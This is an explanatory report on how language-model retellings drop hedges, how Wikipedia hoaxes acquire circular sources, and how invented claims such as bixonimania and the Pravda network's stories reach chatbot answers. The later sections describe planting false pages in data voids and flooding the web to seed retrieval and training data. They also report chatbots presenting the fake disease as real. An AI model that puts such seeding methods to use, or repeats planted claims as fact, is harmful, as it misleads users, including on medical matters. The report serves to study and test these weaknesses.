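Ghafouri and Ferrara's prompt in every chain asked the model to share "the important parts", which implies leaving things out. Most people would probably drop the hedges too if given that instruction. The results therefore can't separate the model's own tendencies from the effect of the instruction.

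*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) gives good reason to worry that instructions shape the results of experiments in which language models retell stories. It reviews 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models and finds that 91.1% break at least one of six rules for a valid design. One rule is that the instructions must not produce the result by themselves. The review also repeats a telephone game from *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which 15 copies of a model passed on short stories and were told to be as accurate as possible. The new run used GPT-3.5, with 100 chains for each of three instructions. The stories drifted from the originals significantly faster when the models were not told to be accurate.

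The same run showed no significant difference between giving the model no instruction about accuracy and telling it to be "as inaccurate as possible". This doesn't show that the two are equivalent, because the p-value was 0.079, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. The result also may not hold for newer models, since GPT-3.5 is very old. In an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, human judges decided that the information had changed in 45.5% of GPT-3.5's retellings, but in only 9.5% of GPT-4's.

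Both models in that study also made the stories longer, under a prompt designed to make them paraphrase, but Gemini cut the library article by about three quarters when asked for the important parts. So language models don't always shorten what they retell, though shortening looks like the most basic effect of retelling in people. The loss of hedges might depend on the instruction too. A simple test would be to send the library article through some chains with only the instruction "pass this on" and others with "keep every qualification".

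*The PIMMUR Principles* also criticises Perez and colleagues for having models with no lasting memory paraphrase a text, since people absorb a story and retell it later. This is a fair objection to using models as stand-ins for people. It has little force here, because an answer engine does write from text it is given, and the review exempts studies of how groups of machines behave. Answer engines also get instructions from the company and the user, so the changes that matter are the ones they make under those instructions.

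### How much changes after one or two retellings?

An answer engine usually retells a page once. If the page was already a model's summary, the answer is a second retelling, and chains could grow longer as models cite one another's text. Readers are unlikely to see a hundredth retelling. The half-lives that Ghafouri and Ferrara report give a rough idea of how much detail is lost in chains of realistic length. If a kind of detail disappears at a steady rate, with a half-life of $h$ retellings, the share left after $n$ retellings is $0.5^{n/h}$.

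| Kind of detail | Half-life (retellings) | Left after two retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 1 | 25% |
| Votes, dates, people's names | 7 to 57 | 82% to 98% |
| Places, organisations, amounts of money | over 100 | over 98% |

The lower rows are probably too optimistic, since the real losses were fastest at the start. Even so, after two retellings a text keeps nearly all its names and figures but only a quarter of its hedges. Real answer engines have short chains of retelling, which is a good reason to discount most of the losses in the experiment, but not the loss of hedges.

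### Do the human predictions hold for models?

The record of human retelling suggested that qualifiers disappear before vivid details. Gemini's hedges did vanish about as fast as "apparently" did when people retold the gang legend, but the quotations, which were among the liveliest parts of the library article, lasted hardly any longer. Names and amounts survived. For models, a better prediction is that qualifiers disappear before names and numbers. A model retelling the stolen-kidney email, for example, would probably drop any "reportedly" before it dropped "New Orleans". That would make the legend harder to judge, because a named city makes a story sound checkable.

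The prediction that emotionally charged versions spread more has less support. Gemini toned down strong feeling and nearly eliminated disgust, the emotion with the best evidence that it helps stories spread among people. Yet ChatGPT-3 favoured negative and threatening details in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's experiments. The models and texts differ, so the two results may conflict. Both could also be right if models keep frightening events but drop the frightened tone. The disgusted post was about a writer's feelings towards a former employer, whereas the rat in the soft drink is disgusting however calmly someone describes it. A flat tone may not limit a legend's spread much, since the stolen-kidney email had one too.

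None of these chains tested whether falsehoods spread best where reliable information is scarce, because every model received a text to work from. The job-change posts offer a small hint that models may invent more when the text gives them little detail. The plain version ended up with invented neighbourhoods and a light rail line, while the final version of the most excited post, which was about twice as long, stayed close to what the writer had said. Two printed examples are far too few to establish a pattern, but it would be easy to test by giving a model shorter and shorter versions of the same legend and counting what it adds.

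## How did false claims gain sources and survive on Wikipedia?

Folklorists rarely find the first person to tell a legend. Wikipedia makes the search easier because it keeps the old versions of its articles. The linguist Ben Zimmer traced "fluffle", supposedly a northern Canadian word for a group of rabbits, to an edit from 2007. By 2023, when he found the edit, the word had been appearing in books for years. Records like these let researchers follow how a baseless claim acquires respectable sources and how long it lasts before someone removes it.

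### How citogenesis works

Wikipedia's rules require editors to use reliable sources that readers can check. The rule fails when a source took its information from Wikipedia in the first place. Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd, named this problem citogenesis in 2011. It has four steps:

1. Someone adds a claim to an article without giving a source.
2. A journalist or author repeats the claim in print, often without mentioning Wikipedia.
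3. An editor finds that publication and cites it in the article as the claim's source.
4. Other writers see a sourced claim and repeat it, which gives editors more publications to cite.

The supposed inventor of the electric toaster, Alan MacMasters, went through all four.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2012 | A lecturer at the University of Surrey warns students not to rely on Wikipedia, and mentions that its toaster article falsely names a friend of his as the inventor. After the lecture, a student called Alex replaces the name with that of a classmate, Alan MacMasters, and adds that he invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. |
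| February 2013 | Alex writes a separate biography of MacMasters, with a photograph of himself edited to look Victorian. |
| 2013 onwards | Alex and other editors add more details. Newspapers, museums and government bodies repeat the story, and editors cite some of them in support of it. |
| 2014 | During the Scottish independence referendum, organisations with Scottish Government funding use the toaster as evidence that an independent Scotland could succeed. |
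| July 2022 | A student in Kent hears about MacMasters in class, notices that the photograph looks edited and posts about it on Reddit. Members of Wikipediocracy, a forum for critics of Wikipedia, work out that the whole article is a hoax. Wikipedia's editors label it as one and mark it for deletion. |

The dates come from the most detailed accounts of the hoax. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* puts the first edit in 2011.

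Over those ten years, a Scottish primary school held a day for MacMasters, and a chef on a BBC cooking show made a dessert in his honour. When the Bank of England asked the public who should appear on the £50 note, he was among the 989 eligible names. Alex later said he first saw the harm in the joke when he found MacMasters in a book about Victorian inventors.

The third step matters most because any editor could have deleted the claim for lack of a source before then, but afterwards an editor who doubted it had to argue that several newspapers were wrong. Alex had also written in the biography that the toaster sold badly, which helped explain the lack of older evidence, since a failed product leaves few traces.

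Dates can reveal citogenesis. In 2014 someone added to the Wikipedia article on the comedian Dave Gorman that he had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When another editor questioned this, the reply cited a newspaper article published after the edit. A source newer than the claim isn't always a copy, but it deserves suspicion. Most readers never compare the dates, because they would have to search the Wikipedia article's old versions.

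Even people who know the right answer can have trouble correcting a Wikipedia article. A 2009 edit gave 1991 as the release year of the Casio F-91W watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. People who contacted primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the correct year was 1989, but the error was hard to remove because Wikipedia's editors trust sources like the BBC. Editors restored the correct year only after the television station KSNV reported on the mistake in 2019, giving them a source to cite.

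Citogenesis is so hard to detect that its prevalence is practically impossible to measure, according to Input.

### Brazilian aardvarks and medieval Russia

In 2008 a student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". Four British newspapers used the name on 21 June 2010, in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The Daily Express reported "about 10 Brazilian aardvark in Cumbria", and Metro called the coati "a kind of Brazilian aardvark". The four newspapers probably worked from the same material, since they covered the same subject on the same day. If so, all four stories may trace back to one person who read the name on Wikipedia. The name later appeared in books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge.

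The false claim that coatis are also called Brazilian aardvarks could become true, because a name becomes real once enough people use it. Newspaper articles could not make the toaster story true in this way, since they can't make MacMasters exist. "Fluffle" also became a real word through use. Editors removed it in 2010, and it came back in 2015 with a source from 2011.

*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) reports that a user called Zhemao wrote 206 fake entries about Russia in the Middle Ages on Chinese Wikipedia between 2019 and 2022. These hoaxes didn't need help from newspapers, because an author with that many articles can make them support one another. A reader who doubted an invented battle could click on the general's name and find a biography that mentioned the battle. The subject probably helped too, because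 few readers of Chinese Wikipedia could easily check medieval Russian history elsewhere.

In the aardvark case, many publications repeated one careless phrase, while Zhemao alone produced what looked like a whole field of knowledge. Both are examples of circular sourcing, and a reader who counted the pages that agreed would have reached the wrong conclusion in either case.

### Why do copies look like evidence?

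Several sources that agree are good evidence if each found out for itself. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a claim has odds of 1 to 99, which is a 1% chance of being true. Let a source's strength, $s$, be how many times more likely it is to carry the claim if the claim is true than if it is false. With independent sources, the reader multiplies the odds by each strength in turn:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n$$

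Five independent sources of strength 3 multiply the odds by $3^5$, or 243. The new odds are 243 to 99, a probability of 243/342, or about 71%. One such source gives odds of 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

If the other four sources copied the first, the right answer is 3%. They would have printed the claim whether or not it was true, so each has a strength of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A reader who counts all five separately would judge the claim "probably true" instead of "almost certainly false", even though only the first source provides any evidence.

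In practice, a copy may be slight evidence for a claim, because newspapers sometimes check a claim and drop it. Giving each of the four copies a strength of 1.1 raises the probability from about 3% to about 4%, still far below 71%.

The mistake is easy to make because readers can count the sources but usually can't see that one copied another. Serbian Wikipedia's article on Mustelodon, an extinct mammal that someone had invented on the English site, was a rare exception. It ended with a note that all the data came from English Wikipedia and that the scientific literature had none. The note, quoted in Enwebb's *The longest-running hoax* (2020), called the animal's validity "questionable". The Serbian article still stayed up until English-language editors exposed the original.

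### How long do hoaxes last?

Editors catch most hoaxes on Wikipedia almost at once. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that editors of the English site had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new articles, usually within an hour of their creation, in a process called patrol. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year after patrol.

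A hoax that survived its first day had much better prospects, with a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The survivors may have been better made, or few people may look closely at an article once a patroller has passed it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that survival times alone can't show whether a hoax was skilfully made or carelessly checked.

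The 1% is probably an underestimate, because the study could only count hoaxes that editors eventually caught. When the researchers ran a detection program over Wikipedia's history, it flagged a biography of Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, that had been online for almost seven years. A biography of Jacob Isaacson, an American composer whom a musician had invented for a performance at a film festival, lasted more than 17 years before an editor nominated it for deletion in 2026.

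The study also covers only whole articles about things that don't exist. False sentences in genuine articles, such as the coati's nickname, are much harder to count because Wikipedia has no label for a single invented fact, so nobody can say whether 92% of them disappear within a day. The MacMasters hoax began as one of these sentences and didn't get its own article until a year later.

### What is in a copy of Wikipedia?

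A company that copies Wikipedia to train a language model also copies the hoaxes that are online that day. Long-lived hoaxes make up a much larger share of those than of all the hoaxes people create.

Suppose people create 100 hoaxes a day. Ninety-two last one day, seven last 30 days and one lasts 730 days. After two years, the number of each kind online is the number created per day times the number of days each lasts.

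| Lifespan | Created each day | Online on any date | Share of those online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 92 | 92 | 9% |
| 30 days | 7 | 210 | 20% |
| 730 days | 1 | 730 | 71% |

In this illustration, the longest-lived hoaxes are 1% of those created but about 71% of the 1,032 in the copy. The hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues counted come to fewer than ten a day, but the shares would be the same with ten a day as with 100. The shares do depend on how long the hoaxes last. If the longest-lived hoaxes lasted one year instead of two, they would make up 55% of the hoaxes in the copy.

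So Wikipedia can be very good at catching hoaxes and still pass on mostly the ones it is worst at catching. If someone copies the site while a two-year hoax is online, the hoax will be a year old on average, and other websites may already have repeated it. Deleting the article later doesn't remove the hoax from the copy or from those websites, and some hoaxes have persisted even after their author confessed.

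The calculation covers only what a model's training text contains, not whether the model learns a claim that appears in one article among millions.

### Do obscure hoaxes last longer?

Enwebb, who organises a group of editors working on articles about bats, argues that hoaxes last longer in parts of Wikipedia that few people visit. Isaacson's biography, for example, had less than one human reader a day. The article on Mustelodon, an invented fossil animal, had a couple of views a day and lasted 14 years and 9 months after it went up in November 2005. It gave the fossil's location as near "the northern border of Panama", but there is only sea to Panama's north. In 2008 an editor proposed deleting the article because no scientific journal mentioned the animal, but another editor objected without giving a reason, and it stayed. It spread to four other language editions and apparently to a 2019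 book about cats.

The larger study gives this idea only modest support. Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the median was three views a day, compared with 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was only −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Kumar and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that only obscure hoaxes survive longest. Twenty-four hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each before editors caught them.

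Their list of famous cases includes the Bicholim conflict, an invented war whose article held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years. MacMasters fits Enwebb's argument less well, because the hoax about him lasted ten years even though newspapers and museums were telling people about him. Obscurity protects a hoax because fewer people who might doubt it see it, but a prominent hoax can also survive if the people who check it find citations that support it.

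Kumar and colleagues also used five months of Wikipedia's server logs to count the links that led readers to hoaxes. Of the 213 hoaxes with usable visits, 84% had at most one such link and 7% had five or more. These counts are of little use for measuring circular sourcing, because they leave out newspapers that copy a claim without mentioning or linking to Wikipedia. That kind of copying does the most to make a claim look independent.

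### Does attention attract hoaxes?

People seem to create hoaxes near subjects that are already drawing attention. Elebiary and Ciampaglia tested this on 83 known hoaxes by measuring traffic to the genuine articles that each one linked to. They compared the week before the hoax appeared with the week after:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{before} - \text{after}}{\text{before} + \text{after}}$$

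"Before" and "after" are the median traffic in each week. If the linked articles had 120 views before and 80 after, the result is 40/200, or 0.2. A positive result means traffic was higher before the article was created. Elebiary and Ciampaglia made the same calculation for the genuine articles created on the same day as each hoax. In 75 of the 83 cases, the hoax scored above the average for those genuine articles.

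The average gap was about 0.12. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.1227 to 0.1234, is far too narrow for 83 articles that differed this much, so the count of 75 is the safer result. The sample may also be biased, because it came from a public list of hoaxes that had lasted more than a month or attracted press coverage, and a hoax about a busy subject may be more likely to make the news.

If the result holds, it fits the older finding that rumours gather around subjects people care about. It also complicates the argument about obscurity, because a popular subject may give someone the idea for a hoax, even though the hoax lasts longer if few people read it. An invented minor figure in a famous war would benefit from both the war's popularity and the figure's obscurity.

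*HOAXPEDIA* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) cites this study for nearly the opposite claim, that hoaxes attract more attention than other articles after their creation. The source is real and easy to find, but readers who relied on the citation would get the wrong result.

### Can anyone spot a hoax by reading it?

Kumar and colleagues tested how well ordinary readers can tell hoaxes from genuine Wikipedia articles. They took 64 hoaxes that had survived at least a month and 64 genuine articles that, as a group, matched them in length and layout. They made 320 random pairs, each with one hoax and one genuine article, and had ten people judge each pair without searching the web. People picked the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a program picked it 86% of the time.

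Unlike the people, the program had the author's editing record, earlier mentions of the subject in other articles and the pattern of links around the article. When the researchers restricted it to the article's appearance, it scored 47%, about the same as guessing. That was almost inevitable because the two groups of articles looked so similar overall, even though the articles in a given pair could differ. People did better than this version, presumably because they could understand the text, but both did much worse than the program that had information about where the article came from.

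Length and layout misled the human readers, who tended to suspect the shorter article with fewer links even though the hoax was more often the longer one. The hoaxes they found hardest to recognise were about 2.7 times as long as the easiest. Readers judged "TV5 (Malaysia)" correctly only a third of the time, compared with 96% for "Mama Mo Yeah".

Some hoaxers appear to mention their subject in another article before creating the hoax. Among hoaxes that lasted at least a month and drew regular readers, 24% were first mentioned in another article less than an hour before they appeared, compared with under 5% of genuine articles. Users who had not logged in made 45% of the first mentions of these hoaxes, compared with 19% for genuine articles, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers. A hoaxer could avoid this sign by waiting longer after the first mention.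 MacMasters's name had been in the toaster article for a year before he had a biography.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke's dataset, Hoaxpedia, contains 311 hoaxes and about 30,000 genuine articles on similar subjects. The two groups are almost identical in average word length, sentence length and reading difficulty. The best language model trained on the full texts, RoBERTa-large, could still separate them fairly well. Its F1 score was 0.84 when there were two genuine articles for every hoax and 0.79 when there were 100. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the hoaxes and raises few false alarms. With the same change in ratio, the score of a smaller model, Albert-base, fell from 0.67 to 0.11.

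Hoaxes on Wikipedia itself are surely much rarer than one in 100, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose a program catches 80% of hoaxes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine articles. Given 10,000 genuine articles and ten hoaxes, it would flag about 100 genuine articles and eight hoaxes, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right.

A second program scored between 0.80 and 0.88 using only the dates of edits. Hoaxes typically had bursts of editing at the beginning and end of their time on Wikipedia, with very little in between. But Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke attribute the last burst to the discussion about deleting the article. The program may therefore be recognising hoaxes that editors have already caught, since an undiscovered hoax wouldn't have that last burst.

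They also found that language models such as Llama 3 were worse at predicting the words of hoaxes than those of genuine articles. This might be because text about invented subjects differs from text about real ones, or because the models had seen the genuine articles during training, while many of the hoaxes had disappeared from Wikipedia by then.

### What does Wikipedia do about AI-written articles?

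Language models make it easy to produce the long, well-formatted articles that human readers tend to trust. On 20 March 2026, the volunteer editors of English Wikipedia accepted a rule against using the models to generate or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age. An earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

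Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the rule's two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May, which requires translators to know both languages. That requirement helps prevent mistranslation, but it doesn't stop someone from accurately translating a hoax. The Mustelodon hoax spread to four other languages independently of this rule.

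English Wikipedia's ban on editors using AI was still in force in October, when IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) described its aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales had said in June that AI could not edit articles directly. He said that newer models invent fewer facts but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

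Enforcing the ban takes a lot of human work. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes how volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup look for suspicious wording, then check the edit history and the sources. Administrators can quickly delete pages with clear signs of machine writing, but a high score from AI-detection software alone is not enough, because people sometimes write in the same style.

The volunteers' example is an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, in which an AI-written passage cited real German and French publications that had nothing to do with the point. The French one was about a different organism. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Wiki Education, which trains new editors, spot-checked their citations in 2025 to make sure the sources were real. The beetle article would have passed that check, because finding the problem required reading the sources.

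The ban does little about citogenesis, because it covers how editors write articles, not how journalists write the sources those editors cite. A reporter can still use a chatbot that repeats a Wikipedia error, and an editor can then cite the report. The ban also doesn't apply to AI-written pages on other sites, such as the encyclopaedia Grokipedia. It wouldn't have prevented the MacMasters, Zhemao and Mustelodon hoaxes either, because people wrote them without a language model.

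A fall in readership might also make false claims on Wikipedia less likely to be caught. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reported that human traffic to the site had dropped by 8% while visits from AI bots had grown. The MacMasters hoax ended because a student opened the article and examined the photograph closely. Someone who gets the same information from an answer engine may never see the photograph and cannot edit the article there.

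### Two predictions about sourcing and survival

Answer engines will probably treat copies of a claim as independent confirmation. An engine receives the text of several pages, and copied claims seldom come with a note of where they originated. A test could give the engine one page supporting an invented claim and one disputing it, then add four reworded copies of the supporting page. The prediction fails if the copies make the engine no more likely to confirm the claim. A second version could state that the five supporting pages come from the same source. If the engine still favours the claim, undisclosed copying can't fully explain the result.

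Obscure hoaxes should also outlast prominent ones in AI answers, though the evidence from Wikipedia is weaker here. When a famous hoax is exposed, newspapers write about it, and a search for the claim then finds the debunking. An obscure hoax may leave behind only a deletion discussion that few people will read, while copies of the claim remain online. To test this, researchers could choose hoaxes exposed at about the same time, with similar numbers of surviving copies but very different readerships, and ask answer engines about them every few months. The prediction fails if the engines keep repeating the prominent ones for just as long. It is more likely to hold for answers that draw on retrieved pages than for answers from a model's weights, because a claim that appeared on only one or two pages may be too rare for the model to have learned.

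## How does an invented claim get into AI answers?

A hoax on Wikipedia has to get past patrollers and editors before people rely on it. An invented claim can reach an answer engine more easily, because the engine may need to find only a page or two containing it. In 2024, a researcher made up a disease to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They did, and later that year a medical journal published an article that cited it.

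### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, noticed while teaching students about language models that few of them knew where the training text comes from. She wanted to show them how a loose mention of a condition could turn into "a full-blown disease" in the models, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

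In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about bixonimania, a disease that supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Two papers followed on a preprint server, a website where researchers post studies that haven't been peer reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, put the disease's frequency at 1 in 90,000 people and described a program that detected it with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, reported a trial in which blue light darkened the skin around people's eyes.

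The team filled both papers with jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly translates as "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The first paper calls its accuracy impressive because "this entire paper is made up", and labels one reference, a link to the team's blog, as fictional. The second reports recruiting "Fifty made-up individuals". Both thank the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Other clues take some knowledge to spot. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red light, and the second mentions skin types Q and Z, although the medical scale runs from I to VI.

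Most of these clues appear far down the page. Neither preprint opens by denying that the disease exists, although SEE Check, a fact-checking network that interviewed Osmanovic Thunström, reports that the first paragraph did so. The abstracts, which search tools usually display, leave out the jokes. Their only clues are the wrong wavelengths and, in the second paper, the odd skin types. A person or program that read only the abstract would have seen what looked like ordinary research. Language models tend to drop qualifiers first when they retell a text, but here an excerpt could omit them before a model retold anything.

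Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples of what followed, from a report in Nature. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* adds the answer engine Perplexity to the list.

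Some of these replies came from asking about bixonimania by name, which is a leading question. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. A person with pink eyelids would therefore have needed a fairly long conversation to get the false diagnosis. These press accounts quote examples without counting them, so they show that several products repeated the claim but not how often.

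### The journal article

The hoax gained a respectable source on 27 November 2024, when *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) was published. The paper reports a study of 250 real patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Its discussion section cites the second preprint for the sentence "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". POM stands for periorbital melanosis, the medical name for dark circles.

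The invented claim was convenient for Banchhor and colleagues because it offered a possible reason why their patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. They also changed it slightly. The preprint's abstract ends by calling for further research, but they describe research on the mechanism as "underway", which makes the disease sound a little more established than it did in the preprint.

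Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check that they probably found the preprint by asking an AI for rare conditions to include, received a credible-looking reference and didn't read it. If so, the hoax went from a chatbot to a journal and then back to chatbots. But this is her guess, and they could have found the preprint with an ordinary search. She also believes the journal article made chatbots present the disease more confidently, because other scientists had reviewed it. That is plausible, but checking it would require chatbot answers to the same questions from before and after November 2024.

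The article stood for 16 months before the journal retracted it in March 2026, after Nature asked about it. The journal cited "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The preprint server withdrew the second paper, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 10 April 2026, three days after Nature published its report and almost two years after the paper went up.

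In March, ChatGPT's answer to Nature called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it presented the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. After the report came out, several chatbots began describing the disease as a hoax. By then, a search for the word would find a Wikipedia article and plenty of press coverage exposing it. The chatbots may also have improved, but the change in their answers is poor evidence of that, because the pages available to them had changed too.

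### Did the disease get into the weights?

Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes training data. She chose blogs and preprints partly because Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, collects such material and AI companies train on it. She also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. It would be useful to know whether chatbots learned about the invented disease in training or retrieved it from a web page, because the two cases need different corrections.

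The answers given in April 2024 very probably came from retrieval. Models are normally released months after their knowledge cutoff, so a chatbot answering in April is very unlikely to have learned in training a word coined that spring. The preprints also seem to have mattered less than the coverage implies. The first went online on 26 April, so any answer from earlier in the month must have relied on the blog posts.

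The later answers could have come from training data or from a search. By 2025 some models had probably trained on the preprints, and possibly on the journal article. ChatGPT's reversal in March 2026 might mean that it searched one time and not the other, that it found different pages, or simply that its answers vary.

A researcher could test whether a claim came from training or from web search by turning search off. If the model still connects bixonimania with blue light, or supplies the figure of 1 in 90,000, it must have those details in its weights. The question would have to avoid mentioning light or screens, or the model could guess. This test works best on models with a knowledge cutoff between mid-2024 and March 2026. Models with later cutoffs may have learned about the hoax and its exposure together.

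### Why can one page be enough?

In 2019 Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids, or topics with few reliable pages, as a weakness of search engines. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots that search the web. If no credible source has covered a topic, a false claim about it is more likely to appear in a chatbot's answers.

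Some data voids exist because journalists and scientists have neglected a real subject, but an invented subject always begins as a void. No doctor writes a page explaining that bixonimania isn't real until somebody claims that it is, so the first false page is the only one on the subject.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a topic has $b$ false pages and $g$ reliable ones, the false share is

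$$\frac{b}{b+g}$$

Ten false pages make up 1% of the pages on a topic with 990 reliable ones, and 91% on a topic with only one reliable page. If there are no reliable pages, a single false page makes up 100%. Search engines rank pages instead of picking them at random, so the true chance of retrieving a false page will differ from these figures, but ranking can only help if there is a better page to rank higher.

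Two people tested this in early 2026. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray describes publishing an article on a personal blog about an invented change to Google's search rankings, which it said Google had approved over leftover pizza. Within 24 hours, AI Overviews was presenting the change as real, although Ray's blog was the only source. When asked about the pizza, it repeated that detail and connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza-related questions in 2024. A BBC journalist ran a similar test with a ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, placing himself first. Google's products and ChatGPT repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

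Google told the BBC that data voids can lead to poorer results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. It also pointed out that hardly anyone would search for hot-dog-eating journalists, which is a fair objection to treating such tests as a measure of harm.

Ray thinks data voids are no excuse for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and one result from the pizza test supports this view. ChatGPT found the same invented ranking change but added that the announcement didn't match Google's formal communications. So an engine with only one page to go on can still check for other evidence that would exist if the claim were true, which in this case would be an announcement from Google.

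An ordinary results page would also have shown Ray's article with nothing to contradict it, so the answer engine may not have exposed many more people to an unchallenged claim. But a written answer usually leaves out the clues that a claim is doubtful. A person looking at search results can see that the only source is somebody's blog, and someone who clicked on a bixonimania preprint could have noticed the reference to Sideshow Bob.

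### Did Russian websites groom the chatbots?

The Pravda network is a large group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suspected that the people behind the sites were deliberately flooding the web with false stories, a tactic it called "grooming", in the hope that the stories would enter the training data of language models or the search indexes that chatbots use.

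Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain most cases of AI answers repeating invented claims. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, that it used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and that it mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

They ran their own test on 22 April 2025, using 13 questions they had written or borrowed, based on the network's claims. They put each question to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, with four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

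If flooding the web had worked, they reasoned, links to the network should turn up for all sorts of questions. If data voids were responsible, the links should be concentrated on topics that reliable media had not covered. The 13 questions fell into three groups:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers linking to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 questions) | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's own questions (5) | 160 | 14 (9%) |
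| Very specific claims from Pravda stories (5) | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The result fits the data-void explanation and gives some support to the older idea that falsehoods spread best where reliable information is scarce. But the sample is smaller than it looks, and the zero in the table is based on only three questions. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers in every session, differing in only 3 to 4% of cases on whether they supported the claim, so asking one question 32 times adds much less information than asking 32 different questions.

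The products also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Copilot gave 104 of the answers and nearly all the Pravda links, so around 30% of its answers must have included one. Gemini gave most of the false answers, about 14 of the 21, which is 13.5% of its own answers.

This mismatch is a problem for the data-void explanation. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support, so the pattern of links can't explain the other 17. Those may have come from other websites, from the model's own guesses, or from false stories it learned in training, which is one of the two routes NewsGuard proposed. A story learned in training would leave no link in the answer. The study is therefore decent evidence about when Copilot links to Pravda sites, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone has groomed a model through its training data.

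Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots were making things up, because the answers contained no invented web addresses and several chatbots supported the same false claims. But chatbots might also agree on a falsehood because they trained on the same text, so this argument doesn't favour data voids over grooming.

How the chatbots presented the links also matters. Of the 30 answers that linked to a Pravda site without using it to support the claim, only one identified the site itself as a source of disinformation. About a third treated it as one source among "conflicting reports". Readers of those answers saw the claim challenged, but they may have thought the dispute was genuine.

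The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters' dispute suggests. By the arithmetic above, a flood of false pages has a large effect only on topics with little other coverage. The Pravda sites mostly translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so they will fill some voids without aiming at them. Alyukov and colleagues point out that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate much more on obscure topics. That is a good argument about the network's intentions, but a user can receive a false answer about a biological laboratory whether or not the network was aiming at that void.

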